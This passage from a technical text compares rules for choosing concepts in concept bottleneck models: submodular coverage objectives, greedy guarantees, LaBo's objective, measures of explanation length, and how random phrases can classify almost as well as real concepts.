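The usual measure of coverage is facility location. The name comes from a planning problem in which a company opens *k* warehouses and each customer uses the best one. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1981), in *Maximizing Submodular Set Functions*, list a location problem among the well-known special cases of submodular maximization. For concepts, every candidate in the pool is a customer and every chosen concept is a warehouse. If $\phi_{ij} \ge 0$ is the similarity between concepts $i$ and $j$, the objective is

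$$F(T) = \sum_{i \in V} \max_{j \in T} \phi_{ij}, \qquad F(\emptyset) = 0.$$

To prove both properties, let $m_i(T)$ be candidate $i$'s similarity to the closest concept in $T$, or 0 if $T$ is empty. Adding concept $j$ raises $m_i(T)$ by $\max(0,\, \phi_{ij} - m_i(T))$. This increase is never negative, so $F$ is monotone. If $S \subseteq T$, then $m_i(S) \le m_i(T)$, because the maximum over $T$ includes everything in $S$. Adding $j$ therefore raises $m_i(S)$ by at least as much as it raises $m_i(T)$. Summing over all candidates gives $\Delta(j \mid S) \ge \Delta(j \mid T)$, so $F$ is submodular.

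The proof requires non-negative similarities, but cosines and correlations can be negative. Suppose the pool contains only "praises the food" and "criticizes the food", with a correlation of −0.8. Either concept alone has a coverage of $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, and both together have a coverage of 2, so the second adds 1.8, nine times what it would add by itself. Replacing negative values with zero restores both properties. Taking absolute values also restores them, and makes sense for correlations if a linear predictor will use the scores.

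### Coverage of the restaurant concepts

With the correlations from the restaurant example as similarities, A ("praises the food") covers itself at 1, A′ at 0.9, B at 0.1 and C at 0, for a total of 2.0. A′ also totals 2.0, while B totals 1.2 and C totals 1.0. If the tie goes to A, coverage alone selects C ("good value") next. This avoids the duplicate, but C ranks above B ("staff are attentive") only because B is slightly correlated with A. A and C together have an $R^2$ of 0.450, compared with 0.556 for A and B.

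Coverage doesn't depend on the rating, so the objective also needs a discriminability term, which here is $\alpha$ times each concept's correlation with the rating. A is still the first pick, and the next table shows the gains for the second pick.

| Candidate after A | Coverage gain | Correlation with rating | Total at α = 0.2 | Total at α = 1 | Total at α = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A′ | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 7.06 |
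| B | 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 6.90 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 1.30 | 4.60 |

The objective selects C when $\alpha$ is below 0.5, B when it is between 0.5 and 10, and A′ when it is above 10, where the objective does little more than rank concepts by individual correlation. The safe range also depends on the budget. With a budget of three concepts, the objective already selects the duplicate A′ instead of C as the third concept once $\alpha$ exceeds about 3.2.

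Coverage counts every candidate once, so topics that are repeated in the pool get more weight. If a language model writes forty phrases about food and three about price, a price concept can add at most 3 to the coverage. A second food concept that is closer to the forty food phrases than the first by 0.1 on average adds 4, so it is chosen over the price concept.

### The argument for the guarantee

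Let $S^*$ be the best set of $k$ concepts, and let $T_i$ be the greedy set after $i$ rounds.

1. Since $f$ is monotone, adding the greedy choices to the best set can't lower its value, so $f(S^*) \le f(S^* \cup T_i)$.
2. Since $f$ is submodular, adding the members of $S^*$ to $T_i$ one by one gains at most the sum of what each would gain alone, so $f(S^* \cup T_i) \le f(T_i) + \sum_{j \in S^*} \Delta(j \mid T_i)$.
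3. Since the greedy loop takes the largest gain available, no term in this sum exceeds $f(T_{i+1}) - f(T_i)$.
4. Since $S^*$ has $k$ members, $f(S^*) - f(T_i) \le k\,\big(f(T_{i+1}) - f(T_i)\big)$.

Each round therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best value. The gap starts at $f(S^*)$, because $f(\emptyset) = 0$, and after $k$ rounds

$$f(T_k) \ge \Big[1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)^k\Big] f(S^*) \ge \Big(1 - \frac{1}{e}\Big) f(S^*) \approx 0.632\, f(S^*).$$

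The exact bound is 75% for two concepts and 65% for ten. Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016), in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, credit the result to Nemhauser and his coauthors (1978). The tie between A and A′ doesn't affect the bound, since *Optimization of submodular functions* points out that the argument works with any tie-breaking rule. With extra rounds, a greedy set of $2k$ concepts reaches at least 86% of the best value for $k$ concepts, and a set of $5k$ reaches at least 99%.

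Greedy selection can miss the best set when one vague concept is somewhat similar to all the others. Suppose a pool has two phrases about food, two about staff, and "a great evening out". The similarity is 0.8 within each pair, zero between the pairs, and 0.6 between the vague phrase and each of the other four. Greedy selection picks the vague phrase first because it has the highest coverage, 3.4, and adding any second concept brings the total to 4.0. One food phrase and one staff phrase would reach 4.2. Greedy selection still gets 95% of the best value, well above the guaranteed 75%.

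A better guarantee requires far more computation. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, consider starting from every set of $q$ concepts and completing each one greedily. For ten concepts and $q = 1$, the guarantee rises from 65% to 69%, but with 300 candidates the search takes about 300 times as long. They prove that no algorithm with a comparable number of computations can guarantee more.

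### Lazy greedy

Ordinary greedy selection recomputes every remaining candidate's gain in each round. Lazy greedy, a shortcut described in *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization*, avoids most of this work. With a submodular objective, a candidate's gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its current gain. The procedure therefore sorts the candidates by their last known gains and recomputes only the top one. If that candidate's new gain is at least as high as the next candidate's old gain, the procedure adds it to the set. Otherwise, the procedure moves it down the list and checks the new top candidate.

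In the restaurant example at $\alpha = 1$, the gains in round one are 2.60 for A, 2.58 for A′, 1.70 for B and 1.30 for C, so the algorithm selects A. In round two, it recomputes the gain of A′, which is now at the top of the list, and finds that it has dropped to 0.68. It then recomputes B's gain as 1.40. This exceeds C's old gain of 1.30, so the algorithm selects B without recomputing C. In round three, C's recomputed gain is still 1.30, so C is selected ahead of A′. This takes seven calculations instead of nine. The saving grows with the pool, because most candidates in a long list never come near the top.

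Lazy greedy isn't safe for $R^2$. F starts with a gain of zero, so lazy greedy wouldn't recompute that gain while any other candidate had a positive one, even though F's gain rises to 0.141 after E is selected.

### LaBo and its premises

LaBo, the image method of Yang and colleagues, selects concepts separately for each class. From the phrases that 500 GPT-3 sentences yield, it keeps 50 per class by default. For class $m$ with candidates $V_m$, it greedily maximizes

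$$\alpha \sum_{j \in T} D_j + \beta \sum_{i \in V_m} \max_{j \in T} \cos(e_i, e_j).$$

The part with $\beta$ is facility location on the wording of the phrases, as represented by CLIP's text encoder. For discriminability, LaBo averages the CLIP similarity between concept $j$ and the training images of each class, then divides these averages by their sum to get shares $p_{jm}$. The measure is the negative entropy of the shares,

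$$D_j = \sum_m p_{jm} \log p_{jm}.$$

It is 0 if a concept matches only one class and $-\log N$ if it matches all $N$ classes equally.

As written, the whole objective is not monotone, although Yang and colleagues describe it that way. $D_j$ is never positive, so a concept that adds little coverage lowers the total. Adding $\log N$ to every $D_j$ makes all the values non-negative. This raises the value of every set of $k$ concepts by the same $k\alpha \log N$, so neither the best set nor the greedy choice changes. The guarantee then holds for the shifted objective. The coverage part also needs non-negative cosines, which CLIP usually produces for short phrases.

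Another weakness of the entropy term is that it doesn't depend on the class the concept is a candidate for. A concept that matches few classes scores well on it even if they are the wrong ones. In the CIFAR-10 model, one of the three concepts with the largest weights for "horse" is "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which describes a truck.

The published weights look extreme. $\alpha$ is $10^7$ on ten of the eleven datasets and $10^8$ on ImageNet, while $\beta$ is at most 100. This is partly because the entropies hardly differ. If a concept has an average similarity of 0.25 with one of ten classes and 0.20 with the other nine, its $D_j$ is only 0.0025 above the minimum of −2.303. But on ImageNet $\beta$ is zero for every amount of training data, so coverage doesn't affect the choice there.

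### What selection did for LaBo

The next table compares LaBo's objective with four simpler ways of choosing 50 concepts per class. The values are average accuracies on eleven image datasets.

| Selection on images | 1 image per class | 4 images per class | 16 images per class | All training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.24% | 70.42% | 78.29% | 85.06% |
| Highest similarity to the class | 54.59% | 67.17% | 77.32% | 84.88% |
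| Coverage only | 59.73% | 70.82% | 78.90% | 85.60% |
| Discriminability only | 60.99% | 70.93% | 77.90% | 85.31% |
| Both | 63.03% | 71.88% | 79.10% | 85.71% |

With one image per class, the full objective beats random choice by 3.8 points, but with all the data it leads by less than 0.7. A predictor with enough examples can find useful weights for almost any 50 concepts, so the choice matters less. Choosing the concepts most similar to the class is worse than choosing at random in every column, probably because those concepts tend to be similar to one another and to fit related classes too. The comparison with random choice also favors the full objective because Yang and colleagues tune its two weights on validation data.

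Fifty concepts per class make 500 for CIFAR-10 and 50,000 for ImageNet, which is a lot for a readable explanation. Yang and colleagues also tried smaller budgets with their own objective. With all the training images, accuracy was 78.95% for one concept per class, 83.83% for five and 84.66% for ten. They didn't repeat the comparison with random choice at these sizes, where a good selection rule should matter more. Because concepts are selected separately for each class, two classes can keep the same concept in different words.

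Yang and colleagues asked human judges to assess the five concepts with the largest weights for each of 20 classes per dataset. *Factuality*, the share of images from the class that the judges said a concept describes, was 24.0% with the submodular objective and 22.8% with random selection. *Groundability*, the corresponding share of the ten images that CLIP matches most closely to the concept, was 14.1% with the objective and 22.5% with random selection. Yang and colleagues suggest that the objective favors more specific concepts, which are harder for CLIP to recognize. On ImageNet alone, however, the objective improved both measures.

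The groundability result also matters for text, because a model can score a specific concept inaccurately, as CLIP does. Neither part of LaBo's objective measures how reliable the scores are. Adding a non-negative reliability value for each concept would keep the objective monotone and submodular.

With yes/no scores for texts, negative entropy would also favor rare concepts. Suppose "praises the food" is true of 80% of good reviews and 20% of bad ones, and "mentions a birthday" is true of 1% of good reviews and no bad ones. The food concept gets −0.50 and the birthday concept gets the maximum of 0, even though it doesn't apply to 99% of the good reviews. Correlation with the label doesn't favor rare concepts in this way.

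### Diversity and log-determinants

Yang and colleagues expect high coverage to make a set diverse, but the two aims can conflict. Coverage compares the chosen concepts with the pool, while diversity compares them only with each other.

Suppose a pool has ten food concepts with pairwise similarities of 0.7, five staff concepts with pairwise similarities of 0.5, and "mentions the weather", which has a similarity of 0 to all the others. Each food concept has a similarity of 0.2 to each staff concept. Once a food concept has been selected, adding a staff concept increases coverage by 0.8 for itself and 0.3 for each of the other four, or 2.0 in total. Adding the weather concept increases it by 1.0. A coverage objective therefore picks a staff concept, while a pure diversity objective picks the weather. Diversity is attractive when the pool is clean, but it tends to select irrelevant or badly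 worded phrases when the pool contains them.

The simplest way to reward diversity is to subtract a penalty for each similar pair. If $q_j$ is the quality of concept $j$, the objective is

$$\sum_{j \in T} q_j - \lambda \sum_{\{j,l\} \subseteq T} \phi_{jl}.$$

Each concept already in the set can only lower the next one's gain, so the objective is submodular. But it isn't monotone, so step 1 of the argument above fails. If we measure a concept's quality by its correlation with the rating, the concept chosen after A is A′ when $\lambda$ is below 0.1, B when it is between 0.1 and 2, and C when it is above 2.

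Pairwise penalties treat "would recommend the place" (concept D) as moderately similar to each of A, B and C, and can't detect that the three together determine it. A log-determinant can. If $R_{TT}$ is the matrix of correlations among the chosen concepts, the gain of concept $j$ under the objective $\log \det R_{TT}$ is

$$\log\big(1 - R_{j \mid T}^2\big),$$

where $R_{j \mid T}^2$ is again the share of the concept's variance that the chosen ones account for. After A, this is −1.66 for A′, −0.01 for B and 0 for C. For D after A, B and C, it is minus infinity. The gains are never positive, so this objective is submodular but not monotone. Adding the identity matrix fixes that: for any positive constant $c$, $\log \det(I + c R_{TT})$ has both properties and the 63% guarantee applies.

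### Criteria for judging text

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, apply a log-determinant to text. Their goal is a short list of criteria that helps a language model judge which of two responses is better. For each training pair with a known preference, a language model writes criteria and revises them until a judge that uses them picks the preferred response. Greedy selection then shortens the growing list by maximizing the coding rate. If the columns of $E_T$ are the embeddings of the chosen criteria and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, the coding rate is

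$$\frac{1}{2} \log \det\Big(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |T|}\, E_T^\top E_T\Big).$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5. With the restaurant correlations in place of $E_T^\top E_T$, all four concepts tie for the first pick. If we pick A first, C comes next with a gain of 0.294, then B with 0.171. A′ would then add 0.002, about the cutoff that Xie and colleagues use, and an exact copy of A would lower the value by 0.029.

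The gain can be negative because the formula divides by the size of the set. Xie and colleagues use this to decide when to stop, and their selection ends after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria. But the division removes the guarantee, because the objective is no longer monotone or even submodular. For example, if a set contains "praises the food" and "good value", which are uncorrelated, adding a copy of "praises the food" lowers the coding rate by 0.025. If the set already contains a second copy of "good value", the same addition raises the rate by 0.025. Dividing by the budget instead of the current size would restore both properties without changing the value of any set that uses the full budget, but stopping would then need a separate rule.

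Xie and colleagues test the criteria on two benchmarks that measure how often a judge picks the better response. The judge is Qwen3-32B.

| Criteria given to the judge | RewardBench2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.55% | 85.67% |
| Random selection | 79.11% | 86.80% |
| Selection by coding rate | 82.27% | 88.11% |

About half of the improvement comes from using tested criteria at all, and the other half from choosing them by coding rate. Coding rate is compared only with random choice, so a plain duplicate filter might work as well. The results also transfer only loosely to concept bottleneck models. The judge reads the whole list at once, so redundant criteria may make its judgments worse, whereas a linear layer can give a redundant concept little weight.

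*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) chooses criteria for grading text by Fisher information, which measures how much a criterion's verdict narrows down the quality of a response. With half as many criteria to judge during reinforcement learning, the average score on four datasets stayed within 0.1 points of a standard method that judged all of them. In the usual item response model, verdicts are independent once the quality is known, so information is additive across criteria and taking the top *k* is optimal. But two paraphrases of a criterion then count as independent evidence, so a pool with many near-duplicates would need filtering first.

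### High coverage and poor prediction

The main objection to submodular selection is that its guarantee applies to the objective rather than to accuracy. In the restaurant example, greedy selection on coverage picks A and C, which have the highest coverage of any pair, but their $R^2$ is only 81% of what A and B achieve. If most of the pool describes the decor and the decor has no effect on ratings, the set with the best coverage may predict almost nothing.

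The 63% guarantee can also be weak even for the objective itself. Suppose every two phrases in a pool have a cosine of at least 0.6, which can easily happen when all of them are short and about restaurants. Any single concept then reaches at least 60% of the maximum conceivable coverage, so a guarantee of 63% adds very little. Subtracting 0.6 from every cosine makes the guarantee meaningful again. The subtraction lowers the coverage of every non-empty set by the same amount, so the choice stays the same, but the 63% now applies to the coverage beyond what any single concept is sure to reach.

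A substitute objective is easier to justify when labels are scarce. Coverage needs no labels, and LaBo's advantage over random choice was largest with one labeled image per class. With so few labels, forward selection would have little basis for choosing among sets of concepts, because many would fit the training set perfectly.

A submodular objective can also use the labels more directly than a sum of individual correlations does. With yes/no scores, it can count the pairs of reviews with different ratings that at least one chosen concept tells apart. This count is monotone and submodular for the same reason as the count of reviews in the first example. A near-duplicate of a chosen concept adds only the pairs that the set doesn't already separate. This count is still a substitute for accuracy, because a pair separated by a scoring error counts as much as one separated by a real difference.

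### A weaker guarantee for $R^2$

Forward selection avoids the substitute and maximizes $R^2$ itself. $R^2$ is monotone but, as E and F show, not submodular. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, measure how far an objective is from being submodular and adjust the guarantee accordingly. Their submodularity ratio is

$$\gamma = \min_{L,\,S} \frac{\sum_{j \in S} \Delta(j \mid L)}{f(L \cup S) - f(L)},$$

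where $L$ is any subset of the concepts that the greedy loop chose, and $S$ is any set of at most $k$ concepts outside $L$. The numerator adds up what the concepts in $S$ would gain separately, and the denominator is what they gain together. For a submodular objective, the ratio is never below 1. For E and F with nothing else in the set, it is $0.25/0.391 = 0.64$.

The rest of the argument barely changes. In step 2, the separate gains add up to at least $\gamma$ times the remaining gap, so each round closes at least $\gamma/k$ of that gap. Forward selection therefore reaches at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best $R^2$. With G ("plans to come back") in the pool and a budget of two, the worst case is adding E and F after G. Their separate gains are 0.026 and 0 and their joint gain is 0.088, so $\gamma$ is 0.29 and the guarantee is 25%. Forward selection actually reaches 84% of the best $R^2$.

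Near-duplicates weaken this guarantee much less than they weaken older ones. Many earlier bounds depended on the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which approaches zero when two concepts are nearly identical. In the restaurant example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.1, but $\gamma$ is 1 for a budget of two, so the full 63% guarantee applies. Das and Kempe prove that $\gamma$ is at least the smallest eigenvalue over all sets of $2k$ concepts. In their experiments, the correlation matrices were close to singular, yet $\gamma$ was considerably larger than the smallest eigenvalue.

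They also derive bounds for orthogonal matching pursuit and for ranking by individual correlation, and Elenberg and colleagues improve the first of these bounds. For the restaurant example with a budget of two, the guarantees compare with the results as follows.

| Selection rule | Guaranteed share of the best $R^2$ | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by correlation | 53% | 66% |
| Matching pursuit | 10% | 100% |
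| Forward selection | 63% | 100% |

Matching pursuit has the weakest guarantee but finds the best pair, so comparing worst-case bounds is a bad way to choose between rules.

Elenberg and colleagues extend the theory from $R^2$ to other measures of fit, including the log-likelihood of logistic regression. They show that $\gamma \ge m/M$, where $m$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the log-likelihood when only a few weights change. Forward selection and matching pursuit then reach at least $1 - e^{-m/M}$ of the best improvement in log-likelihood. Since $m/M$ is at most 1, this method can't prove that an objective is fully submodular. For logistic regression, the curvature is proportional to $p_i(1 - p_i)$, which is close to zero for confident predictions. The guarantee is therefore very weak when a few concepts separate the classes almost perfectly, though a small ridge penalty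 keeps $m$ above zero.

Calculating $\gamma$ for a real pool is impractical because $\gamma$ is a minimum over a huge number of sets. Das and Kempe note that even finding the smallest eigenvalue among all subsets of a given size is NP-hard. The smallest eigenvalue of the full correlation matrix is easy to compute and gives a valid lower bound, but it will be close to zero in a pool full of paraphrases. The theory helps to explain why forward selection copes well with near-duplicates, but checking whether it chose well from a particular pool of 300 still requires testing the chosen concepts on new texts.

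## Accuracy, explanation length and redundancy under different rules

The accuracy of the chosen concepts on new texts is hard to judge without knowing how long the explanation is, because a rule that keeps 200 concepts will usually beat one that keeps ten, even if it chooses them badly. Length is also hard to count, because a model that is short for someone checking one class can be long for someone checking the whole model.

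### Three ways to count

Let $W_{jm}$ be the weight of concept $j$ for class $m$, and let $N$ be the number of classes.

The *model length* is the number of concepts with a non-zero weight for at least one class. The budget *k* limits this number.

The *class length* is the average number of non-zero weights per class. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, call it the number of effective concepts, or NEC:

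$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{m} \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[W_{jm} \neq 0].$$

The *prediction length* is the number of concepts that account for nearly all of one prediction. De Santis and colleagues start from the contributions $u_j = |s_{ij} W_{jm}|$ of all concepts to class $m$ for input $i$. They sort them from largest to smallest, as $u_{(1)}, u_{(2)}, \ldots$, and find

$$\min\Big\{\kappa : \sum_{r=1}^{\kappa} u_{(r)} \ge \tau \sum_j u_j\Big\},$$

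with $\tau = 0.95$. The average over inputs and classes is the number of contributing concepts, or NCC.

In the earlier DBpedia example, each of the fourteen classes kept five concepts of its own. The next table compares that model with one in which all classes share ten concepts.

| Model | Concepts in the model | NEC | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten shared concepts, each with a weight for every class | 10 | 10 | 140 |
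| Five concepts per class, none shared | 70 | 5 | 70 |

The first model has a seventh as many concepts to check, but its explanation of each class is twice as long. Real models differ just as much. On TinyImageNet, an image dataset with 200 classes, *Concept Flow Models* compares its tree of concepts with a flat model that uses LaBo's concepts. Both use 400 concepts and are about 70% accurate, but the tree's NEC is 92 and the flat model's is 369.

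Prediction length also depends on how the scores are coded. Suppose a model has 300 yes/no concepts with equal weights, each true of 2% of reviews, and a review has six of them. If "no" counts as 0, those six make up the whole prediction. After standardization, each "yes" becomes 7 and each "no" becomes −0.14, so the 294 absent concepts together contribute as much in absolute value as the six present ones, and it takes 271 concepts to reach 95% of the total. Both versions make identical predictions if the weights and intercept are adjusted for the new coding.

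On images, as on text, the five largest weights per class are no substitute for a short model. Srivastava and colleagues' test on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, deletes all the other weights and counts the predictions that change. For the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues 49% changed, and for LaBo 81%. For the model that Srivastava and colleagues had trained to an NEC of 5, only 0.12% changed. (The average does hide some long explanations, since a few of its classes use noticeably more than five concepts.)

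### Equal length by which count?

Comparing methods at a single explanation length can be misleading because their ranking can change with length. On ImageNet, at an NCC of 5, De Santis and colleagues measured an accuracy of 62.2% for the label-free model and 60.2% for a model built on sparse autoencoder features from CLIP. Averaged over six lengths from 5 to 30, the sparse autoencoder model was more accurate, at 70.0% compared with 69.1%.

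To reach a target NEC, Srivastava and colleagues fit an elastic net at 50 penalties, take the fit with the nearest NEC, and delete its smallest weights until it matches the target. This method doesn't work for a model whose design gives every concept a weight for every class, because the only way to lower such a model's NEC is to remove concepts entirely. They report accuracy at an NEC of 5 and the average over the same six lengths.

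*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses that kind of model. Its selection rule trains *k* free vectors to classify the images, with a penalty that keeps them close to the embeddings of the candidate phrases, and then replaces each vector with the nearest phrase not already taken. With 32 concepts for all 200 bird species, the model reaches 60.3% accuracy, about the same as LaBo with 200. At an NEC of 5, however, it can use only five concepts in total, while a sparse model for ten classes can use up to fifty. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10.

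| Matched on | Concepts chosen by Yan's rule | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Model length of 8 | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| NEC of 5 | 53.7% | 67.6% |

The same rule is 14 points better than random selection under one way of counting and 14 points worse under the other. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because they use different image encoders and the first combines results from two papers. But you would expect this reversal when one side may use ten times as many concepts.

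De Santis and colleagues point out that NEC is also awkward for tasks with few classes. An NEC of 5 limits a three-class model to 15 concepts in total, and a model with a single yes/no output to five. Negative restaurant reviews may complain about the food, the wait, the noise or the bill, so a sentiment model may need thirty concepts even if each review involves only three. A limit on NCC allows this. Many text tasks have only two to five classes, so model length and prediction length are usually more informative for them than NEC.

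Models with the same reported NEC may still give explanations of different lengths. *Concept Flow Models* reports 90.7% for its tree and 85.9% for a flat model on CIFAR-10, both at an NEC of 5. Without any penalty, the tree's reported NEC is 7. However, this tree spreads 60 concepts over four nodes, and each node has at least two of the ten classes below it. Unless the nodes share many concepts, the average class must depend on at least $2 \times 60/10 = 12$ concepts, so the tree's explanations may be longer than the reported NEC suggests.

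### Why random words classify well

High accuracy doesn't show that a model relies on what its concepts mean. Yan and colleagues replaced GPT-3's bird descriptions with phrases of one to five random English words. With 512 phrases, the random ones were as accurate as the real descriptions, and with 256 they lost little accuracy. Their accuracy dropped sharply only at smaller sizes, such as 64.

*Concept Flow Models* repeats the test on CIFAR-10, with random phrases such as "glowing arc monument" in a flat model.

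| Random phrases | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.5% | 72.0% | 84.0% | 89.8% | 91.3% | 92.6% |

With 60 concepts, LaBo's selection reaches 90.9% accuracy and random phrases reach 89.2%, so the meaning of the concepts contributes less than two points. On ImageNet, with 1,000 concepts, the difference is 0.04 points.

On the bird photographs, though, 400 of LaBo's concepts reach 65.1% and 400 random phrases only 52.2%, which conflicts with the result of Yan and colleagues. This may be because random phrases need longer training before a predictor can use them fully. Yan and colleagues trained the predictor for up to 5,000 passes over the data, while *Concept Flow Models* trained it for up to 200.

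The explanation is linear algebra. Suppose the score of concept $j$ is the product of the phrase's embedding $t_j$ and the input's embedding $z$. A weighted sum of scores is then

$$\sum_j w_j\,(t_j \cdot z) = \Big(\sum_j w_j t_j\Big) \cdot z,$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier on the embedding. If $z$ has $d$ numbers and the pool has $d$ linearly independent phrases, the weights can produce any such classifier, whatever the phrases mean.

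With fewer concepts, the predictor can reach only some of these classifiers. Srivastava and colleagues prove how close $k$ random directions come on average. If $w$ is the classifier to imitate and $v$ is the largest variance of the embedding in any direction, the expected squared error is at most

$$v\,\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\,\|w\|^2 \quad \text{for } k < d,$$

and zero for $k \ge d$. If the variance is the same in every direction, random directions reproduce a share $k/d$ of the classifier's variance. For a text embedding with 768 numbers, that is 4% with 30 concepts, 27% with the 208 film-review concepts of Sun and colleagues, and 62% with their 476 DBpedia concepts. Classification needs less than these shares suggest, because the right class only has to come out on top. In the CIFAR-10 test, 64 random phrases are only an eighth of the embedding's 512 dimensions.

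Text models that score concepts by embedding similarity have the same weakness. A pool of several hundred such concepts might classify well even if the phrases had no apparent connection to the task. Comparing the pool with the same number of random phrases would show how much the wording contributes to accuracy.

### Do small budgets or yes/no scores stop the leakage?

Srivastava and colleagues argue that a small NEC limits leakage, because accuracy with random directions drops quickly as NEC falls. These are their results at an NEC of 5, all on images.

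| Dataset and image encoder | Random directions | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| ImageNet, trained on ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| Birds, trained on the birds | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

The last row doesn't fit the argument, because with an encoder already trained on these birds, five random directions per species beat the label-free model by 15 points. Such an encoder probably puts each species in its own tight cluster, so many directions separate some species from others. A language model fine-tuned on the classification task may do the same for texts, in which case a small NEC may not be enough protection.

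Selection also helps the random baseline. On the bird data, the elastic net uses the labels to pick about five directions per class from 512. The larger a pool of meaningless candidates is, the better its best few will predict the label.

Yes/no scores are another defense, because a sum of yes/no values is not a linear function of the embedding. Ten yes/no scores can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of text. But if each score comes from applying a threshold to a similarity score, a large number of them can still reveal the embedding. For random directions with a threshold of zero, the share of yes/no scores on which two texts differ estimates the angle between their embeddings. With 500 scores, the standard error of that share is at most 2.2 percentage points.

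A separate language model that reads the text and answers a question about each concept gives better protection. If the question is whether a restaurant review describes a "glowing arc monument", the answer would almost always be no, which leaves the predictor little to use.

Researchers later found a larger leak in VLG-CBM itself. On the birds, its accuracy is 75.79% at an NEC of 5 and averages 75.82% over lengths from 5 to 30, so shortening the explanation seems to barely reduce accuracy. De Santis and colleagues traced this to the training labels for the concepts. To save computation, VLG-CBM looks for a concept only in images of the class it was written for. The concept is therefore never marked as present in any other class, which makes its label almost a copy of the class label.

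They replaced the concepts with random words and still got nearly the accuracy of the original opaque classifier, at an NCC of about 1.5. When they looked for every concept in every image, accuracy fell and again depended on explanation length. Real concepts then beat random words only slightly, and only in short explanations. The repaired model reached 69.1% accuracy at an NCC of 5, but it was poor at detecting its own concepts, with an average AUC of 62%, where guessing gives 50%.

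Sun and colleagues correct their scores for text by the same rule, setting a concept to zero on every text from another class. Random phrases might therefore do nearly as well here too, and a low NEC wouldn't reveal the problem. At an NCC of 3 to 5, the concepts that De Santis and colleagues take from the classifier itself do better than random words. From an NCC of about 10 upward, the two perform similarly, and even in short explanations random words are far more accurate than chance. De Santis and colleagues conclude that limiting the length reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

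### Five rules compared on images

*Concept Flow Models* compares five selection rules inside its tree, where each node uses its own concepts to choose among a few branches. The number of concepts per node is the same under every rule, so the rules are compared at equal explanation length. The main experiments use 60 concepts in total for CIFAR-10, 202 for UCF101 (human actions) and 400 for the bird dataset.

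| Selection on images | CIFAR-10 | UCF101 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.25% | 81.79% | 57.54% |
| Highest average similarity to the images | 83.79% | 80.85% | 52.08% |
| "Orthogonality" | 79.31% | 77.51% | 61.63% |
| Submodular, following LaBo | 87.18% | 83.29% | 59.71% |
| Lasso | 92.26% | 85.44% | 65.79% |

Lasso leads the next-best rule by 5.1, 2.2 and 4.2 points. The table gives no spread over repeated runs, but the lasso version's results elsewhere in the paper differ from these by at most 0.8 points, so its lead is probably real. Lasso also has the advantage of fitting a linear classifier to the concept scores, which is close to what each node has to do afterwards. The similarity and orthogonality rules don't use the labels.

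Despite its name, the "orthogonality" rule is a facility-location objective, so it rewards coverage of the pool more than differences between the chosen concepts. Facility-location objectives are submodular, which brings the number of submodular rules to two out of five. Of those two, the one that ignores the labels does worse than random choice on two of the three datasets.

The choice of rule probably matters less in a flat model than in the tree. With 60 real concepts chosen by the submodular rule, the tree reaches 87.2% on CIFAR-10, which is less than a flat model gets from 60 random phrases. In LaBo's flat models, with 50 concepts per class and all the training images, the submodular objective beat random choice by less than a point.

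*Concept Flow Models* attributes the similarity rule's poor result to redundant concepts and credits lasso with choosing complementary ones. But it reports only accuracy and doesn't measure redundancy in the chosen sets. A filter removed phrases with a cosine above 0.9 before any rule ran, so the remaining overlap would be mostly in the scores. The correlations between the chosen concepts would have been easy to report. For the restaurant example, they look like this:

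| Rule | Best two | $R^2$ | Highest correlation | Best three | $R^2$ | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by correlation with the rating | A, A′ | 0.368 | 0.9 | A, A′, B | 0.562 | 0.9 |
| Lasso | A, B | 0.556 | 0.1 | A, A′, B | 0.562 | 0.9 |
| Coverage only | A, C | 0.450 | 0 | A, B, C | 0.646 | 0.1 |
| Forward selection | A, B | 0.556 | 0.1 | A, B, C | 0.646 | 0.1 |

The least redundant pair isn't the most accurate. Lasso looks redundant only at the larger budget, so a comparison at one budget could mislead.

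No text experiment in the earlier sections compares lasso, forward selection and a submodular objective on the same pool. The ranking of the rules in the image results is a reasonable first guess for text, especially the advantage of rules that use the labels. The size of the differences is unlikely to carry over, because it depends on the predictor and on how the concepts are scored.

### Several budgets from one model

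Readers may want explanations of different lengths, for example five concepts for a customer and thirty for an auditor. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chen et al., 2026) addresses this by using one model for several lengths. The simplest way to do so is to put the concepts in a fixed order and use the first *k*. Each longer explanation then contains all the shorter ones, so a reader who asks for more detail still sees the earlier reasons. Forward selection produces such an order automatically. The weights still have to suit each length, because a concept's best weight changes when others are added.

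A fixed order can lower accuracy at some budgets. In an earlier example, the best single concept was G ("plans to come back"), but the best pair was E ("sounds excited") and F ("uses many exclamation marks"), so no order is best for both one and two concepts. Using a separate model for each budget would avoid this loss, but two explanations of the same review might then share no concepts.

### Asking a language model to choose

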